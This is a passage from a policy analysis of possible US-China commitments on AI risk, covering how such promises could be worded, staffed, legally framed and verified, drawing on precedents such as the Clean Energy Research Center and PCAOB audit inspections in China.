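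An implementable commitment might require each defence ministry to publish an order by 30 June 2027. The order would make a named officer responsible for approving each attack that software proposes, and would define "approve" in both English and Chinese. Each government could then see whether the other had issued the order, and officers would know what to do. But however the commitment was worded, neither government could see whether the other side's officers followed the order during a war.

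### "Safe and controllable" in two languages

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, which English usually separates. A safe system does not cause harm by accident, while a secure one withstands attackers, including foreign governments. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable", in the English version Kimmel quotes. A translator could equally have written "safe and controllable".

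Kimmel warns that when both governments use such words, one may mean protecting users and the other protecting its own technology industry from foreign threats. One ministry might carry out a promise of *anquan* AI by testing whether models help people make a pathogen, while another might tell companies to replace American chips with Chinese ones. "Controllable" is also ambiguous, since the user, the developer or the state could be in control.

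The problem seems to be an old one. In the 2015 outcome list, the two countries promised that cybersecurity rules for commercial technology would not "unnecessarily" restrict products by nationality. Each government could decide for itself which restrictions were necessary.

Negotiators could avoid the problem by describing the harm instead. The phrase "tests of whether a model gives an untrained person substantial help in making a pathogen" is clumsy, but it is much harder to read as a policy on chip imports.

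The table applies the test to these promises and to the two AI items in the September 2026 texts.

| Promise | Named actor | Observable act | Date | Terms defined alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commercial hacking, 2015 | Yes | No: depends on intent | Applies at once | Partly: same English text, "intent" undefined |
| Cybercrime dialogue, 2015 | Yes: named ministries | Yes: meetings | Yes | Yes |
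| Control of fentanyl-type drugs, 2019 | Yes: three agencies | Yes: published rule | Yes | Yes: chemical structure |
| SI Dialogue, 2026 | Partly: no agency in the text | Yes: a meeting | Yes: "by" or "in" November | No: "SI" in one text, "AI" in the other |
| Incident channel, 2026 | No | Partly: a line can exist unused | No | No: "incident" undefined |
| Humans in military operations, 2026 | No | No | No | No: no written text |
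| "Safe and controllable" AI | No | No | No | No |

### Where the two countries already mean similar things

Other AI terms translate better. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American government and company documents in their original languages. Reading line by line, they sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy they discussed and graded the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak.

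The overlap was strong on making AI systems reliable, telling users how they work, using AI to improve safety, and consulting outside groups. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, testing and model registration, and weak on privacy, legal liability and information disclosure.

Even moderate overlap can hide large differences. Documents from both countries called for developers to test models before release. The American documents focused on whether a model made it easier to build a chemical or biological weapon. A safety benchmark from CAICT, a research institute linked to the Chinese state, placed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. A model could pass a content test by refusing to print a forbidden recipe and still guide a patient user through the chemistry. CAICT later renamed the category to refer to "red lines", and Siddiqui and colleagues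 saw the two approaches converging.

The comparison is now dated because the researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and the American half relies heavily on a Biden executive order that Trump has since rescinded. The researchers also used discussion to settle disagreements about how to classify the overlap, without measuring how often they had initially agreed. Similar wording in the documents does not show that either government would sign a promise to the other.

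In *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, a longer report on the same project, Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025) set aside subjects they thought too sensitive. They recommended that the governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep such capabilities from non-state actors. Technical standards bodies could take up reliability.

### What 13 experts thought was feasible

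In a 2026 survey, Kimmel asked 13 experts about some of the topics in that report. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on AI safety or in *Track II* talks, which are unofficial meetings between experts from the two countries. They rated 12 topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that official talks would make real progress, and for value in reducing serious risks.

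Both groups broadly agreed that the topics were valuable. But the former officials rated only two of the 12 topics above 50 percent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and thought the topics were more urgent.

On feasibility and value combined, four topics came out ahead:

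- reducing the risk that AI helps someone to make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks from non-state actors;
- renewed talks on nuclear risk.

Kimmel thinks the first three did well because experts can discuss them as technical problems and because the two governments' interests mostly align. He suggests a working group that starts with easy exchanges of information.

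The sample is too small for close comparisons between topics. If one former official changed a score by two points, that group's average would move by almost 0.3. Kimmel also recruited the participants from his own contacts and their referrals, and all the former officials were American. The gap between the groups is more informative than the ranking of topics. People who have negotiated with Beijing expect less from it. Years of failed talks may have made them too pessimistic, but people who run unofficial dialogues also have reason to believe in them.

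### Limits or an exchange of methods

The former officials' pessimism is relevant to a dispute over what the AI talks should aim for. Chris McGuire, who worked in the Biden administration, wants agreements that would "place some constraints on China's development of AI", along with "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". He also wants the United States to tighten its export controls and keep as large a lead as it can, and argues that doing so would not rule out cooperation on safety.

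In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution article, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) quote McGuire and disagree with him. They want technical experts to meet regularly and compare how they find and reduce a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks, weapons and AI failures in critical infrastructure. Neither government would make its own safety measures depend on what the other did. Limits on releasing models might come later, once the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

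They argue partly that China would see demands for limits as an attempt to hold it back. Almost all Chinese models are open source, meaning anyone can download and modify them, so pressure to restrict such models would fall mainly on China. Washington has also encouraged open models at home. Kimmel has a similar worry about Plan A, a more ambitious proposal that includes declarations of computing power and a pause in AI training by 2029. He thinks Beijing may see such plans as a covert way to contain its rise.

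The argument for constraints is that an exchange may not change what either government does. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which MacCarthy and Schonander offer as a model, is open to that objection. By their account, the two governments negotiated only when and where to announce it.

Kimmel says American hawks also object that China benefits from long talks in which it gives up very little. He accepts that either government may want to talk and do nothing, but replies that some risks threaten both countries and are still worth discussing. Talks can also change behaviour without a bargain. If American experts showed Chinese experts a better test for biological risks, Chinese companies might adopt it for their own protection.

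The industry analyst Paul Triolo has suggested something in between, a crisis-management mechanism through which the governments would also define "red lines" on matters such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander consider even that too ambitious for the next phase. They agree with McGuire, though, that export controls should stay out of the safety talks.

An agreement to hold an exchange also needs careful wording. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the United States sent technical experts to the 2024 Geneva talks while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. If the text had named the participating agencies, as the 2015 cybercrime agreement did, it might have prevented this mismatch. It could also have specified the meeting date and the test methods each side would bring.

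The better approach depends on the risk. Each government has reason to stop terrorists from using its companies' models to make a pathogen, whatever the other government does, so sharing methods may be enough. But a country that holds back a powerful model because it may be unsafe could lose ground to one that doesn't. A government may therefore agree to wait only if its rival does the same, and exchanging best practices cannot assure it that its rival will.

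## Resourcing: who carries the promise out, with what powers and money

An agreement to compare safety tests needs people who know how to test a model, while one to hold back a dangerous model needs an official who can order a company to comply. Someone also has to pay these people, and AI specialists can earn far more in industry. The United States and China have run at least two joint technical programmes in which named institutions had both the skills and the money, but neither government has announced anything similar for AI.

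### The Clean Energy Research Center

In November 2009, Obama and the Chinese president, Hu Jintao, announced a joint Clean Energy Research Center and promised it at least $150 million over five years, half from each country (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2009). According to EE World, the US Energy Department would provide $37.5 million, American grant recipients would match that amount, and China would add $75 million. The Center used existing laboratories, where teams worked on energy-efficient buildings, cleaner coal and cleaner vehicles.

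The Department of Energy's *Protocol for Cooperation on a Clean Energy Research Center*, the center's founding text, settles much of what the September 2026 texts on AI leave open. It names one American and two Chinese agencies, has their heads lead a steering committee, and requires a secretariat on each side. A project that shares costs or might produce inventions needs a written annex covering its staff, budget and work plan. Each government normally pays only its own country's researchers, so neither had to ask for money to support the other's scientists.

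The protocol also gives the two sides joint ownership of intellectual property from jointly funded projects, and each may use it in its own country. A project cannot start until the partners agree on a plan for exploiting the results.

By the end of 2015, the Center had supported about 1,124 researchers in the two countries and produced 26 patent applications and 15 products, according to GAO's *U.S.-China Cooperation* (2016), an audit for the US Congress. In one project, researchers used data from a Chinese power plant to model carbon capture at an American one, and found that capturing carbon there could cost much less than they had first estimated. But the auditors could not assess the Center's overall performance, because it had set no targets for its 19 key measures.

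The companies and laboratories that the auditors interviewed had no serious complaints about how the Energy Department handled intellectual property, yet they were still reluctant to share their own. The rules were enough to get them to take part, but they held back their most valuable technology. AI companies would probably be at least as cautious with their models.

The U.S.-China Clean Energy Research Center's *Building Energy Efficiency* dates the second phase of the buildings work to 2016–2021, so that part of the programme lasted through Trump's first term. No third phase followed. Under its terms, the protocol could continue, since it renewed automatically every five years as long as a broader science agreement from 1979 stayed in force. The U.S.-China Perception Monitor's *A Victim of Geopolitical Tensions* recounts that this agreement lapsed in August 2024 after two six-month extensions.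 The two governments renewed a narrower version that December, after the Center's funded research had ended.

### Replacing bomb-grade fuel

China supplied small research reactors to Ghana, Nigeria, Iran, Pakistan and Syria. Each ran on about one kilogram of uranium enriched to roughly 90 percent, which is suitable for weapons. To remove that material, engineers had to redesign the reactor core to run on low-enriched uranium, which can't be used in weapons.

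The China Institute of Atomic Energy, which had designed the reactors, worked with Argonne National Laboratory in the United States to convert them. From 2006, the International Atomic Energy Agency coordinated research on the conversion. Engineers converted the Chinese institute's prototype in 2016, Ghana's reactor in 2017 and Nigeria's in 2018. China made the new fuel and took back the old. The United States paid most of the cost, and Britain and Norway contributed to the Nigerian project.

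The work continued after a change of American president, and engineers converted the Nigerian reactor while the United States and China were raising tariffs on each other's goods. The promise was also easy to keep, because neither government had to give up anything it valued. The benefit was modest, since one reactor held only a small fraction of the uranium needed for a simple bomb.

The reactors in Iran, Pakistan and Syria still had their original fuel in the mid-2020s. The two laboratories knew how to convert them but had no power over the countries that owned them. A government body that can test AI models but has no power over the companies that own them is in the same position.

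### Why the Geneva talks lapsed

Officials from the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side at the Geneva AI talks in May 2024. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. China's science, planning, internet and industry agencies attended only in support, according to Geopolitechs.

Four participants told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they "didn't seem particularly interested in it".

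Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) attributes the lapse mainly to staffing. Generalist diplomats and White House aides ran the talks, rather than institutions with technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them. White House aides usually leave with the president, and the State Department envoy's post also disappeared.

Sullivan's account suggests a simpler explanation, that the new administration did not want the talks. The history of CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, fits both explanations. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and under Trump it was renamed but kept testing models. So a permanent office can outlast a president, but CAISI could hardly have continued talks with Beijing that the White House had dropped.

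### The expertise-authority gap

The Asia Society analysts argue that in both countries, the people who know most about testing frontier models lack the power to act on what they find, while the agencies with that power lack the specialist knowledge. They call this the "expertise-authority gap".

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, is the clearest American example. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). But companies give it access voluntarily, and no company or agency has to follow its advice. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

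CAISI also has little money. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A government loan raises this year's total to about $15 million. Transformer notes that Britain's equivalent has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. CAISI's $15 million is half of what the United States and China planned to spend each year on the Clean Energy Research Center, and that money has to cover all of CAISI's domestic work.

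Other American agencies have more authority or narrower expertise. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, knows a great deal about hacking but is an awkward participant in talks with China. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The Treasury leads the dialogue because the talks grew out of Bessent's trade negotiations. Bessent has the president's trust but a small staff, and his department has little background in AI. The fiscal 2026 budget agreement gave the Office of the National Cyber Director, which has sought the lead on frontier models at home, $20 million for all its work, according to FedScoop's *Executive branch budget pact includes IT investments, less for DOGE*.

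The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's strongest regulator. It controls online content and approves AI services for public use. The industry ministry handles technical standards, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans investment and data centres. The Foreign Ministry represents China abroad, but it has neither the rank nor the technical staff to direct the others.

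CAISI's closest Chinese counterpart is CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which is a network of institutes rather than a government agency. The network does no testing itself, but several of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, which restricts American exports to named organisations, so its participation would be awkward.

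| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | CAISI; Energy Department for nuclear risks | Some CnAISDA members |
| Controlling release | No general authority; Commerce can use export controls | CAC, for services offered to the public |
| Security and intelligence | NSA; the cybersecurity agency CISA | Ministries of State Security and Public Security |
| Industrial policy | Commerce | NDRC; industry ministry |
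| Leading the 2026 dialogue | Treasury | Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also leads the trade talks |
| Known yearly budget for the main testing body | About $15 million | No published figure |

The Asia Society analysts expect it to take one or two years to set up a mix of expert exchanges and political oversight. They would start with risks that both governments recognise, such as cyberattacks and biological misuse. That seems plausible, but the resourcing gap may be partly due to the low priority governments give this work. China created a National Data Administration in 2023 when it wanted one, and Congress could multiply CAISI's budget without noticeably affecting federal spending.

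### The June 2026 executive order

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 was his administration's main attempt to assign these jobs. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs security agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how well a model can hack. The NSA's director then decides which models are "covered frontier models". The Treasury, the NSA and CISA design a framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing such a model to trusted partners. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, is only consulted.

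The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part. The order also provides no new money. It requires the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse on software flaws, but according to the same report, the Treasury did not specifically request 2027 funding for it.

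Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. She proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities, act as independent assessors. The government completed the framework in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

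Secrecy about hacking tests makes the order a poor basis for a commitment to China. If Washington promised to test every "covered frontier model", Beijing would not know which models the promise covered. The secrecy is understandable, since a published threshold could reveal what American agencies can do.

### What Washington can compel

No general federal law requires a company to have a frontier model tested before release. Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on their largest training runs, but Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and to report serious incidents to the state rather than the federal government.

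The strongest federal tool is export control, which lets the Commerce Department restrict the transfer of technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals. In June 2026 Commerce used it to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, out of concern that adversaries could bypass the model's safeguards. The order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the order, but Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among the president's advisers, with little influence from the tests.

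The episode shows that Washington can stop a model quickly, but not that it could keep a promise to apply the same test to every company. The law firm Wilson Sonsini considers any NSA-designated model a strong candidate for export controls, so a nominally voluntary designation could have compulsory effects. But an export ban does not by itself require a company to test its model or show the government the results.

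Several proposals in Congress would change this. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year, although its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million, FedScoop reports. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million and require frontier companies to have a licensed auditor, but would not make them follow the auditor's recommendations. It would also temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

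### What Beijing can compel

The Chinese government has more formal power over its companies. Under rules in force since August 2023, developers must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public an AI service that could influence opinion. Inspectors can require developers to explain their training data and how their algorithms work. The 2017 National Intelligence Law also requires organisations to assist state intelligence work.

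The 2023 rules don't apply to a model that a company builds but doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, which is a large gap. A developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally without registering it. Officials could probably still find out through less formal pressure, but a foreign government could not point to a rule requiring them to.

China has no comprehensive AI law. The State Council, its cabinet, put a draft on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but the draft did not reach the legislature in either year. A law could give one agency clear responsibility for frontier models or confirm the present division of responsibility among agencies.

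### What officials may tell each other

A body that can obtain information from its country's companies may still be unable to share it with the other country. China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires a government assessment before "important data" leaves the country. This broad category covers data that could harm national security or the economy if leaked. A 2024 revision of the State Secrets Law also protects "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if disclosed. A Chinese researcher would be wise to get written permission before showing test results to an American official.

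One Chinese rule limits cooperation over hacking risks. Since September 2021, people who find an undisclosed software flaw may not give the details to foreign organisations, except the maker of the product. If a Chinese laboratory found that a model could break into a widely used program, it could warn the American company that made the program but not CAISI.

American officials face restrictions too. Federal employees can go to prison for disclosing a company's trade secrets without legal authority, and much of the June order's testing is classified. Under export-control law, showing controlled technology to a Chinese citizen, even in Washington, counts as exporting it to China. Published research is generally exempt.

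Congress can also use the budget to block contact. In 2011 it barred NASA and the White House science office, which Kratsios now heads, from spending money on bilateral activities with China. The science office hosted Chinese officials anyway, and congressional auditors found that it had broken the law by spending about $3,500. The Obama administration argued that Congress could not restrict the president's diplomacy in this way. Later spending laws have kept versions of the ban, with an exception for activities the agency certifies as posing no risk of leaking sensitive technology.

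Negotiators could deal with much of this in advance. Each government could issue a standing permission that names its testing body and lists what that body may share, such as test questions, methods and summary results. The permission would not cover model weights (the internal numbers that make up a model).

### Statement, executive agreement or treaty

The legal form of a promise determines who in Washington has to approve it and how easily a later president can drop it. The AI promises so far are non-binding statements. A *treaty*, in American usage, needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. An *executive agreement* also binds the United States under international law but doesn't need that vote.

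| Form | Approval needed | What it adds in US law | After a change of president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binding statement | President | No legal duty | The new president can drop it at once |
| Executive agreement made by the president alone | President, using existing powers | A duty under international law, but no new money or general power over companies | It continues until the president withdraws |
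| Executive agreement approved by Congress | Majorities in both houses | Can come with new powers and money | The president may be able to withdraw but cannot repeal the law |
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | The status of federal law, though it often needs a further law to bind companies | Presidents have withdrawn without asking the Senate |

A treaty might not last, because presidents have withdrawn from treaties without a Senate vote. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Trump left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, each after six months' notice. A treaty also wouldn't necessarily give CAISI power over companies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that some treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out.

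Executive agreements have a mixed record. The 1979 science agreement with China lasted through seven changes of president before it briefly lapsed in 2024. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote, Trump left it, Biden rejoined and Trump left again. The difference probably reflects how controversial each agreement was more than its legal form.

The president could not make some promises without Congress. A 1961 law bars the government from accepting an obligation to limit American armaments in a "militarily significant manner" without a treaty or an act of Congress. The law might apply to a binding cap on military AI, but it would not apply to an exchange of testing methods.

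If the United States and China promised to test commercial models, a short executive agreement could name the two testing bodies and set the dates. Congress would still have to pass an ordinary law requiring American companies to give CAISI access to their models and giving CAISI money to test them. A later president could leave the agreement, but the companies' duty would remain until Congress repealed it.

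## Verification: inspections that have worked between the two countries

A law could give CAISI the right to test American models, but Beijing would have to take Washington's word that the tests took place. Washington would have the same problem with tests in China. Inspections could help, and the two countries already have experience with them. Since 2022, American inspectors have read the files of Chinese accounting firms, which China had withheld for more than a decade. American export officials also visit Chinese companies to check what happened to goods bought from the United States, and a rule from the same year set consequences for China blocking those visits.

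### Audit files: the years of refusal

A company that sells shares on an American exchange must have an outside accounting firm audit its accounts. The auditors keep *working papers*, a record of what they checked and found. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect these firms. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the auditors.

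Foreign firms that audit US-listed companies have to accept inspection by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) too. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, counted more than 50 jurisdictions that complied and two that did not: mainland China and Hong Kong. The PCAOB had been trying to inspect mainland firms since 2007. In Hong Kong it inspected only a few small firms, and the authorities blocked its access after 2010, according to 2022 remarks published by the Chinese site NetEase.

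In 2009, China's securities regulator issued rules that limited American access to audit documents on national security grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, signed a memorandum of understanding with China's finance ministry in 2013. A pilot inspection began only in 2016, and the PCAOB soon concluded that China was not allowing enough access. In a 2021 report, quoted in Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (2021), the PCAOB wrote that Chinese authorities "persistently" took positions that prevented such agreements from being completed or carried out. Chinese companies kept raising money in New York throughout, so China lost very little by refusing access.

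### The delisting law

In December 2020, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to decide each year whether a foreign government is preventing it from inspecting audit firms "completely". If the PCAOB finds obstruction three years in a row, the SEC must ban trading in the shares of every company that used the affected auditors. The PCAOB made its first such finding about China and Hong Kong on 16 December 2021, so the ban would take effect in 2024 if the obstruction continued. The Congressional Research Service estimated that about 200 Chinese companies, worth about $1.3 trillion, were trading on American exchanges.

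The PCAOB still had to judge whether it had enough access. But once it had found obstruction for the third time, the SEC could not waive the ban in exchange for a Chinese concession on another issue.

China started to cooperate before there was any agreement. The PCAOB opened three investigations of Chinese and Hong Kong firms in March 2022, and the Chinese securities regulator began helping with its document requests in April.

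### What the August 2022 protocol allows

On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a Statement of Protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The PCAOB's *China Agreement* (2022) fact sheet sets out three rights:

- The PCAOB alone chooses which accounting firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting Chinese authorities.
- Its inspectors see complete working papers and can keep the information they need.
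- They can interview, and take testimony from, everyone who worked on the audits.

The protocol also lets inspectors read sensitive material in full under a "view only" procedure. Neither government has published the text, reportedly at China's request, and the two described it differently. The Congressional Research Service set their statements side by side:

| Question | American account | Chinese account |
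|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the files? | The PCAOB, independently | The two sides hold "thorough communications" to plan inspections |
| Who hands over the papers? | The PCAOB can transfer information freely | Chinese authorities obtain all the material and pass it on |
| Who attends interviews? | The PCAOB has direct access to staff | Chinese officials take part |
| What about sensitive data? | Inspectors see everything, some of it "view only" | Chinese data laws apply, and the two sides must agree on how to protect it |
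| Where does the work happen? | Not mentioned | Hong Kong |

The Congressional Research Service worried that China could use its part in the process to slow inspectors down or steer them away from sensitive state companies. The differences in the table made this concern reasonable, because the 2013 memorandum had also looked like progress when it was signed.

### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

From September to November 2022, the PCAOB had more than 30 staff in Hong Kong inspecting two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. According to the PCAOB's *PCAOB Secures Complete Access* (2022), neither firm learned of its selection until after the August signing.

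The inspectors wanted to test how far China would cooperate. They chose from the types of audit that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries. They began with five audits and added three as they learned more, one of them because of a firm's disclosure on the first day. They asked for documents in two batches, one halfway through and one at the end, to see whether China would meet both deadlines, and it did. The PCAOB sent China a list of witnesses on 22 August and finished taking their testimony on schedule on 11 November.

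On 15 December the PCAOB withdrew its earlier findings and announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. That reset the countdown to delisting, which Congress shortened from three years to two later that month.

China's account of the autumn inspections differs slightly from the PCAOB's. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2022), the Chinese securities regulator welcomed the finding but said that the documents had passed through Chinese authorities, that Chinese officials had taken part in interviews, and that some personal data had been altered. The PCAOB reported that China withheld and redacted nothing. Both accounts could be true if the inspectors read the full papers on site and took away copies with personal details removed. Outsiders can't tell whether they did, because the text of the agreement is still secret.

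China may also have found full access easier to grant because some of the most sensitive companies were leaving the New York Stock Exchange. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would delist. An AI developer facing inspection could similarly move a sensitive project into a military laboratory that the agreement doesn't cover.

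### What the inspectors found, and access in 2026

The PCAOB published its first reports on the two firms in May 2023 and found serious faults in seven of the eight audits. It had said beforehand that the problems resembled those found in first inspections in other countries. In November 2023 it fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*.

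Critics think this is too little. Amuse on X's *Who's Watching the Watchdogs?*, a hostile opinion newsletter from December 2025, counted seven inspection reports in three years for 47 registered Chinese firms, with faults in 67 to 100 percent of the audits examined. It treats the figures as proof that the 2022 deal was hollow. But the fault rates suggest that inspectors did get real access, since they would probably have found fewer faults if they had been shown only doctored files. Seven reports are too few to show whether Chinese audits have improved.

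Access is still legally in place, and the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* showed no findings of obstruction in effect in December 2025. But *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reported that the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators in February 2026 that a newly appointed board would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. Atkins wanted to know whether there was "robust access by competent auditors". The board has a reason not to investigate too closely, because a finding of obstruction would start the countdown to a ban that would hurt American shareholders as well as Chinese companies.

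In October 2026 the PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China and met the securities regulator's chairman and a vice minister of finance in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). It was the first visit to the mainland by a head of the PCAOB since the agreement took effect. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that Logothetis watched his inspectors at work in Shanghai. China had insisted in 2022 that inspections take place in Hong Kong, but four years of inspections without a scandal seem to have made the mainland acceptable.

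### End-use checks

The second arrangement is the *end-use check*, which the US Commerce Department uses to enforce its export controls. Commerce sends officials to see whether a buyer is genuine and whether the goods are where they should be. Some checks take place before Commerce grants a licence and others after the goods arrive.

In 2004, the United States and China reached an understanding on visits to check how exported American goods are used in China. American officials can't arrive unannounced. China's commerce ministry helps schedule each visit, so it can block one without openly refusing. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce official, told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that the ministry routinely "constrained" the checks and sometimes allowed only half a day for them.

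*Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, describes three ways a check can fail. Officials may be unable to find the buyer at its stated address, the host government may ignore the request or delay the check, or the buyer may be unable to produce the goods or show where they went. Commerce could already put a buyer on its *Unverified List* in any of these cases. Sellers then lose the exemptions that let them ship some goods to that buyer without a licence, and they must get a signed statement from the buyer before shipping other goods.

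On 7 October 2022 Commerce added a timetable. If a host government prevents a check for 60 days after the request, Commerce starts the process of adding the buyer to the Unverified List. If another 60 days pass without a check, it starts moving the buyer to the stricter Entity List. JD Supra's *New BIS Policy Cracks Down* calls this the "60-Day-Two-Step". Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* notes that the second period began that day for buyers already on the Unverified List, so they had until 6 December to be checked.

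The penalty falls on the company even when its government caused the delay, as Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* points out. This is harsh on the company, but it gives every Chinese importer a reason to press the ministry to let American inspectors in. A committee of American agencies adds names to the Entity List by majority vote but removes them only unanimously, so a company is much better off settling the matter within the first 60 days.

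Commerce put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List with the new rule, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. It later removed 27 entities after verifying them, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*, a law firm's notice. These removals suggest, but not conclusively, that the deadline worked. Nine Chinese organisations came off the list on the day of the new rule, before the deadline could have had any effect, so China was already allowing some checks. The share of requested checks that took place each year would be better evidence than the number of names removed.

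A successful check also proves less than an audit inspection. An official who sees a machine in the right building knows where it is that day, but must rely on documents to learn how it was used the month before.

### What changed between failure and success

| | Audits, before the 2020 law | Audits, since 2022 | End-use checks, before October 2022 | End-use checks, since October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
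| Deadline | None | Yearly finding | None | 60 days, then 60 more |
| Penalty for blocking access | None that followed automatically | Trading ban after repeated findings | Possible listing, at no set time | Listing process begins on a set date |
| Access rights | Disputed | Defined list | Visit to inspect goods and records | Unchanged |
| Place | Mainland access refused | Hong Kong, later also Shanghai | Buyer's premises | Unchanged |
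| What China gains from access | Little, since its companies could list anyway | Companies stay listed in New York | Smoother purchases | Companies avoid the Entity List |

In the audit case, all five features changed within two years, so their effects are hard to separate. The end-use checks help a little because Commerce changed only the deadline and the penalty, and some improvement seems to have followed. These two features are therefore the most likely causes, though the evidence for the improvement is thin.

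The audit case suggests that a penalty alone may not be enough. The 2020 law was in force throughout 2021, yet the PCAOB gained no access that year. Perhaps China was waiting until the ban came closer. It may also have needed terms it could defend at home, such as holding inspections in Hong Kong and giving its own regulators a visible role. The Congressional Research Service thought the law "likely prompted" the agreement, and the PCAOB gives the law full credit for it. Neither account explains why China agreed in August 2022 rather than a year earlier or later.

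Because the PCAOB had listed the rights that made up complete access, it could test each one and decide within four months whether China had granted it. Under the 2013 memorandum, by contrast, the two sides could keep arguing about whether China had allowed enough access.

China wanted the inspections to succeed partly because its companies otherwise risked losing access to American investors and goods. The threat would have achieved nothing if the companies had not valued that access.

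### One-sided, commercial and backed by the American market

There are three good objections to applying this to AI. Both arrangements are one-way, with American officials inspecting Chinese firms. They cover commercial records rather than a technology that either military might rely on. And both depend on access to the American market, which China could not easily replace.

The hardest objection to answer is that China has no hold over American AI developers comparable to the one the United States has over Chinese developers. Washington could require Chinese developers to open their test records if they want to list in New York or buy American chips, but that would not bind any American developer. In a commitment between equals, Beijing would want to inspect American developers too. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so China can't threaten to shut them out.

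Access to the American stock market is also a weaker incentive when more is at stake. A Chinese government that believed a model could decide a war would give up several stock listings to keep the model secret.

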